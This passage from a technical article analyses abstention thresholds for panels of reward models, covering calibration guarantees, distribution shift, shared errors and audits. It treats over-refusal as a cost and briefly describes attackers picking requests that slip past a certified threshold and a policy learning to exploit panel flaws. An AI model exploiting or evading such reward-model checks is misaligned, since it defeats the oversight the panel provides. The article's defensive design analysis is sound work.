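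Chow's rule also needs a probability, but a panel supplies only a spread of scores, so the designer needs a reliable way to estimate the chance of a bad answer from the disagreement. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the cut-off matters, so with a cut-off of 10% it makes no difference whether the chance is 2% or 9%. But the estimate has to be on the correct side at every level of disagreement. Suppose people judge a large sample of drafts and find the following.

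| Disagreement | Share of drafts that are bad |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 8% |
| Above 0.25 | 20% |

Chow's rule would block the drafts with the most disagreement and also those with the least, where the models share errors such as overrating the beekeeper's answer C. A threshold that blocks only high disagreement can't block the second group. The designer could add a lower limit, but 88% of the drafts this would block are good, and the models agree on them for the right reasons.

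### A threshold with a guarantee

In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (2026), Rushdi, Khan and Akengin show how to choose a threshold from labelled cases. They studied language models that misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds). They combined seven model runs, scored each quoted passage by how far the runs departed from the majority, and had the system abstain when disagreement was high. They set the threshold using a Clopper–Pearson bound, a statistical upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the errors in a sample.

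The general procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a sample of cases and have people label each draft good or bad.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. For each candidate, count the drafts it would release ($m$) and the bad ones among them ($k$), and compute an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. Among the candidates whose limit is below the target, choose the one that releases the most drafts.

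Step 3 works because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves, the number of bad drafts among those released follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence is the error rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer bad drafts is 5%. With 10 bad drafts among 200, the observed rate is 5% and the limit is about 8.3%. With no bad drafts among $m$, the limit solves $(1-p)^m = 0.05$, which gives roughly $3/m$, a rule of thumb that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites. To show that the error rate is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 released drafts with no bad ones.

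Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so Rushdi and colleagues adjusted their limit with a union bound, which divides the permitted probability of failure among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%, and the limit for 300 faultless drafts rises from 1% to 2%.

Rushdi and colleagues' system abstained on 44% of passages and answered the rest with 94% accuracy, and their procedure certified thresholds near this abstention rate. The labels for the public test were unavailable, so they could not compare their system directly with its competitors. Unlike a quotation, a moral judgement also has no original text that anyone can check it against. A designer who calibrates a moral panel has to decide whose labels count, and the guarantee holds only relative to those labels.

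Such a guarantee limits the average error rate among released drafts, while Chow's rule applies to each draft. Suppose 90 released drafts each have a 5% chance of being bad and 10 each have a 40% chance. The average is 8.5%, which meets a 10% target, but with the costs above, the system should have withheld the ten riskier drafts.

The guarantee doesn't limit refusals either, and a strict target can require many of them. If a share $\mu$ of all drafts is bad and the target is $\alpha$, the smallest possible abstention rate is

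$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

even if the system withholds nothing but bad drafts. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves this and gives an example from a language task. With a target of 10%, a model that was wrong 24% of the time had to abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and a smaller model that was wrong 42% of the time on at least 35.6%. When the limit is this high, the designer needs a better policy more than a better threshold.

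### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) specifies that both sets of cases must be independent draws from one population, and that the designer must fix the model, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. An attacker, a newly trained policy and an unusual user each violate this assumption in a different way.

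A certified error rate is guaranteed only for the population of requests it was certified on, and attackers pick requests because they get past the threshold. Suppose a designer has correctly certified an error rate of at most 5% for answers released on ordinary requests. If attackers then account for one in ten released answers, and all the answers they receive are bad, the overall error rate can reach 14.5%.

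A newly trained policy writes different drafts from the old one. In the earlier example of training with a strong uncertainty penalty, a calibration sample from the old policy would contain answer C in one of 20 drafts, while the new policy writes it in nine of ten. The designer has to collect new labels after each substantial round of training, and can't reuse the old certificate in the meantime.

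A system can meet its target for average error while often failing users with unusual requests, because those requests are too few to raise the average much. If 95% of released answers go to familiar requests with an error rate of 3%, and 5% go to unusual requests with an error rate of 40%, the average error rate is 4.85%, which meets a 5% target.

Calibrating each group separately helps with this last problem. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested a system that answers medical questions by drawing eight answers from one model and looking up evidence if they differ. A simple calibration on all the questions together, with a target error rate of 10%, resulted in 15.7%. A stricter procedure was valid but could not certify any threshold, because the questions on which the answers agreed from the start were so different from the rest. Separate calibration did certify thresholds,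 but it requires more labels. To certify a 1% error rate for 20 groups, a designer would need to label at least 6,000 released drafts and find all of them good. The designer must also know in advance which groups matter.

Tests on altered inputs show that certifying a threshold can leave a model answering almost nothing or still let it exceed its target. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) calibrated thresholds for two language models on ordinary inputs and applied them in nine altered settings. With a target of 5%, most runs produced no certifiable threshold, and the models answered 0.0% and 1.4% of the altered inputs. With a target of 10%, three of the systems answered between 33% and 56%, but each exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests.

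The uncertainty signal can also fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models for geospatial images became more accurate when they abstained on their least confident 10% of cases, but the gain shrank to zero as the images became more distorted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar decline in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital. A standard correction made the classifiers' stated confidence more accurate on average, but didn't help them choose which cases to reject.

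### Why no threshold catches a shared error

Raising the threshold reduces over-refusal but releases more of the bad answers that the models disagree on, and lowering it does the reverse. The table uses the five-member panel from the earlier calculations, with a typical error of 0.10 per model on familiar requests and 0.25 on unusual ones. The last column covers bad answers that all five models overrate by the same amount.

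| Threshold | Familiar answers blocked | Unusual answers blocked | Bad answers with identical scores blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost none | 6% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.005% | 41% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 99% | 0% |

If all the reward models give a bad answer the same score, their disagreement is zero, which is below every positive threshold, so the system does not abstain. Calibration cannot change this because it only chooses the threshold.

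The models differ slightly on the beekeeper's answer C, so a threshold just under 0.03 would block it. But that threshold would also block about 96% of the familiar answers in the table.

Unanimous wrong answers are common in some tests. In the medical system that Wang and colleagues studied, all eight first answers agreed on more than half the questions in three benchmarks, and between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. All eight answers came from one model, so a panel of different models should agree on wrong answers less often.

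Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, studied panels of that kind and derived a formula for how often they agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose that $M$ models have an average accuracy of $a$, that their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, and that a model which errs picks the most tempting wrong answer with probability $s$. The share of questions on which all $M$ pick it is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

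The product is the probability that every model errs, and $s^M$ is the probability that all of them then make the same error. For five models that are each right 80% of the time, with $s = 0.8$, the probability that all five make the same error is 0.01% if their errors are independent, 0.4% at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.9% at 0.5. With four models from different companies, Liu measured shares of 0% on two small sets of competition mathematics problems, 3.0% on graduate science questions and 14.3% on a broad test of knowledge. Abstaining whenever the models disagreed at all would not have removed any of these errors.

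Agreement is still more useful when the models are varied. In Liu's tests, a vote among different models answered 56.7% of one year's competition problems correctly, compared with 36.7% for a vote among repeated answers from one model. Adding more models with the same weaknesses helps much less. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

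Members with different pretraining also did better in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, although they still shared several flaws. Consensus sampling limits risk without labels, but only if enough of the models are safe.

A designer can at least use calibration to measure how common shared errors are. The people who label the calibration cases mark a bad draft as bad even if the panel unanimously approved it, so shared errors count towards the measured error rate. If shared errors alone exceed the target rate, no threshold will meet it, and the designer will know that the panel isn't good enough.

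### Learning from the pattern of scores

*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, called a gate, to predict when an ensemble is wrong, rather than reducing the ensemble's scores to a single number such as their standard deviation. It was tested on ensembles of three or five classifiers that diagnose diseases from medical images. For each image, the gate receives the ensemble's confidence and a measure of disagreement, and it learns from labelled images which combinations of the two go with mistakes. It then predicts the probability of a mistake, which is the kind of probability that Chow's rule needs, and the system rejects the image if that probability is above a threshold.

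Across twelve image datasets, the gate reduced the average error over all levels of coverage by 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. When five classifiers checked brain scans for bleeding, this average error fell from 0.033 to 0.009, and the share of rejected images fell from 17% to 7%. A fixed formula that combined confidence and disagreement lowered the error only to 0.028, and on COVID-19 scans it did worse than confidence alone.

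These results are less informative about disagreement than they seem. The published percentages for the brain scans are consistent with a test set of about 30 images, so one or two images could change them a lot. Nguyen Hong and colleagues measure disagreement by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. That entropy is the same whether all five classifiers give a disease a 60% probability, or three give it 100% and two give it 0%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the confidence already determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. Training on labelled mistakes may explain more of the gain than disagreement does.

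The idea could still help a panel of principle-specific reward models, especially if the gate received every score separately. It might learn that a single low score for avoiding harm is usually a false alarm when the request is about pests or diseased animals, and release the beekeeper's answer A. But a harmful answer that only one model scored low could produce the same pattern, so the gate would also need information about the request. It would not catch errors the models share if the scores look like those of good answers. Nguyen Hong and colleagues warn that the gate depends on good labelled data and can perform worse when its inputs change.

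### Separating unfamiliarity from conflict

Refusal is a poor outcome for both the wedding letter, on which the principles conflict, and the beekeeper's answer, which one model misjudged because it was unfamiliar. Separate signals for conflict and unfamiliarity would let a system treat the two cases differently. Wen and colleagues propose a similar separation for abstention in general. Their framework checks whether a request is answerable, whether the model is confident, and whether the request and answer are consistent with human values, then combines the results.

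On a panel, a designer could train several reward models for each principle. If every principle has the same number of models, the total variance of the scores splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within principles} + \text{variance between the principles' means}$$

If three harm-avoidance models give the wedding letter 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, they agree, so the low score probably reflects a real conflict with honesty. If they give the beekeeper's answer 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is also low, at 0.2, but the scores are clearly too far apart to be reliable. The system could explain the conflict to the letter's author and pass the beekeeper's request to someone who knows about bees.

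With five principles, this design needs 15 reward models instead of five. It would also misclassify some errors as conflict. If all three harm-avoidance models had learned to mark down the word "destroy", they would all give the beekeeper's request a low score too. A measure of how far the request lies from the training data, like the one Xu and colleagues used, could flag some of these cases because it doesn't depend on the scores, but it can't flag errors on requests similar to the training data. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on principle-specific reward models.

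### Asking, answering in part and trying again

Chow's rule extends easily to more than two options, since the system can choose the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a bad answer has a loss of 10 and refusing has a loss of 1. An answer with a 15% chance of being bad then has an expected loss of 1.5, so refusing is better than answering. If asking the user a question adds a loss of 0.2 and the reply lowers the chance of a bad answer to 3%, asking has an expected loss of $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$ and is the best choice. Wang and colleagues mention MediQ, a medical system that asks follow-up questions when it lacks information.

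A partial answer can also be better than a refusal. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a range of responses, which includes answering with a warning and giving several points of view without choosing one. A system could tell the beekeeper how to confirm the disease and whom to call, and withhold only the method of killing. This reduces the damage from a false alarm. However, rewarding such answers in training may produce a policy that hedges everywhere, and an attacker can lie if the system asks a question.

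Sending doubtful cases to a second system can recover some lost coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that passes uncertain cases to another mode of evaluation before it abstains. This judge reached a verdict more often than one that could only abstain when uncertain, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee still held.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small language model on logic puzzles with a penalty for wrong answers, so that it learned to say when it didn't know. Repeating the question after each abstention raised the accuracy of one version from 77.5% to 92.5%. The penalty had to be moderate, because at a penalty of $\lambda = 20$ the model abstained on everything.

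Trying again is riskier when a disagreement threshold decides which drafts to reject. In the same training example, the starting policy usually writes the beekeeper's good answer A, which the threshold always blocks, and otherwise writes B and C equally often. A system that keeps drafting until something passes will therefore return the refusal B half the time and the formulaic answer C half the time. Repeated drafting selects for low disagreement, which favours errors that the reward models share. The designer should limit the number of attempts and send the request to a person if none passes.

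### Checks from outside the panel

Since scores alone can't reveal a shared error, a designer needs evidence that the panel did not produce. For factual questions, the designer can search for contrary evidence. Wang and colleagues took the unanimous answers in their medical tests, retrieved documents that might contradict them, and asked the model again. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

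The check is informative but weak on its own. On one benchmark, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. At those rates, the check would flag 14 to 27 of the wrong answers and 21 to 36 of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues did better by combining it with a test of whether the model's reasons for its eight answers supported one another. With a target of 15%, they could certify about 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of the certified answers were wrong. The check took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for the original answer. It also needs documents that settle the question, and a moral dispute may have none.

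Afrin and Shihab propose a more general method with two anchors, their term for outside measures of quality. Measuring the models' errors against one imperfect anchor creates a problem, because the anchor's own mistakes enter every measured error and look like an error that all the models share. With two anchors, whose mistakes are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the designer measures one model's error against the first and another's against the second. If the anchors' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors, they drop out:

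$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta_1,\; e_k-\eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

The shared part of the error can then be measured. In a simulation, the method's estimate of the variance of the mean error stayed within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625, however noisy the anchors were.

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Afrin and Shihab compare pairs of drafts for the same prompt and add a safety margin for the limited size of the sample. With $m$ pairs, the margin is

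$$C_1C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ limit how far the two drafts' measured errors can differ and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. In their test on school mathematics, $C_1$ and $C_2$ were both 2, $\delta$ was 0.025 and there were 80 pairs, so the margin was 0.61. The typical estimate of the variance was only 0.017. Reducing the margin to that size is what takes the 100,000 or so pairs mentioned earlier. If a person served as one anchor and spent two minutes on each of the 200,000 drafts, the work would take about 6,700 hours.

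Good anchors are also hard to find for moral questions. In the mathematics test, one anchor was a program that checked the answers exactly. Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models as possible anchors, and the models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics and $-0.21$ on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

A regular audit is cheaper, and most developers could start with one. People would judge a random sample of the released drafts, including those with almost no disagreement, and a random sample of the withheld ones. If 300 released drafts contained no bad ones, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers was below about 1%. Judging the withheld drafts would reveal over-refusal, which a certificate for released drafts doesn't measure. An audit doesn't protect against a rare flaw that an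 attacker may later find or the policy may learn to exploit in further training, so the developer has to repeat it as the policy and its users change.

### Which repair addresses which failure

The table omits training the policy to refuse less because the threshold still blocks the improved policy's drafts. Several entries are inferences from the arguments above, since few of these repairs have been tested on a panel of principle-specific reward models.

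| Repair | Over-refusal | Forced abstention | Evasion | Shared errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Less | Harder | Easier | No effect | More bad answers released |
| Lower threshold | More | Easier | Harder | Almost no effect | More good answers withheld |
| Calibration on labelled cases | Measures it if people also label withheld drafts | No protection | No protection | Measures their rate | New labels for each policy and group |
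| Gate trained on the pattern of scores | Probably less | Untested | Untested | Misses those that look like good answers | Labelled mistakes |
| Separate signals for unfamiliarity and conflict | Less | May help to identify the cause | Little effect | Catches some on unfamiliar requests | Several models per principle |
| Questions and partial answers | Less harm from each false alarm | Less harm from each attack | Little effect | Repeated drafting can make them worse | Users' time, more hedging |
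| More varied panel | More, unless the threshold rises too | Depends on the weakest member | Probably harder | Fewer | Building or buying different models |
| Outside checks and audits | Reveal it if they cover withheld drafts | Reveal it afterwards | Reveal some of it afterwards | Reveal some of them | Human work or reliable evidence |
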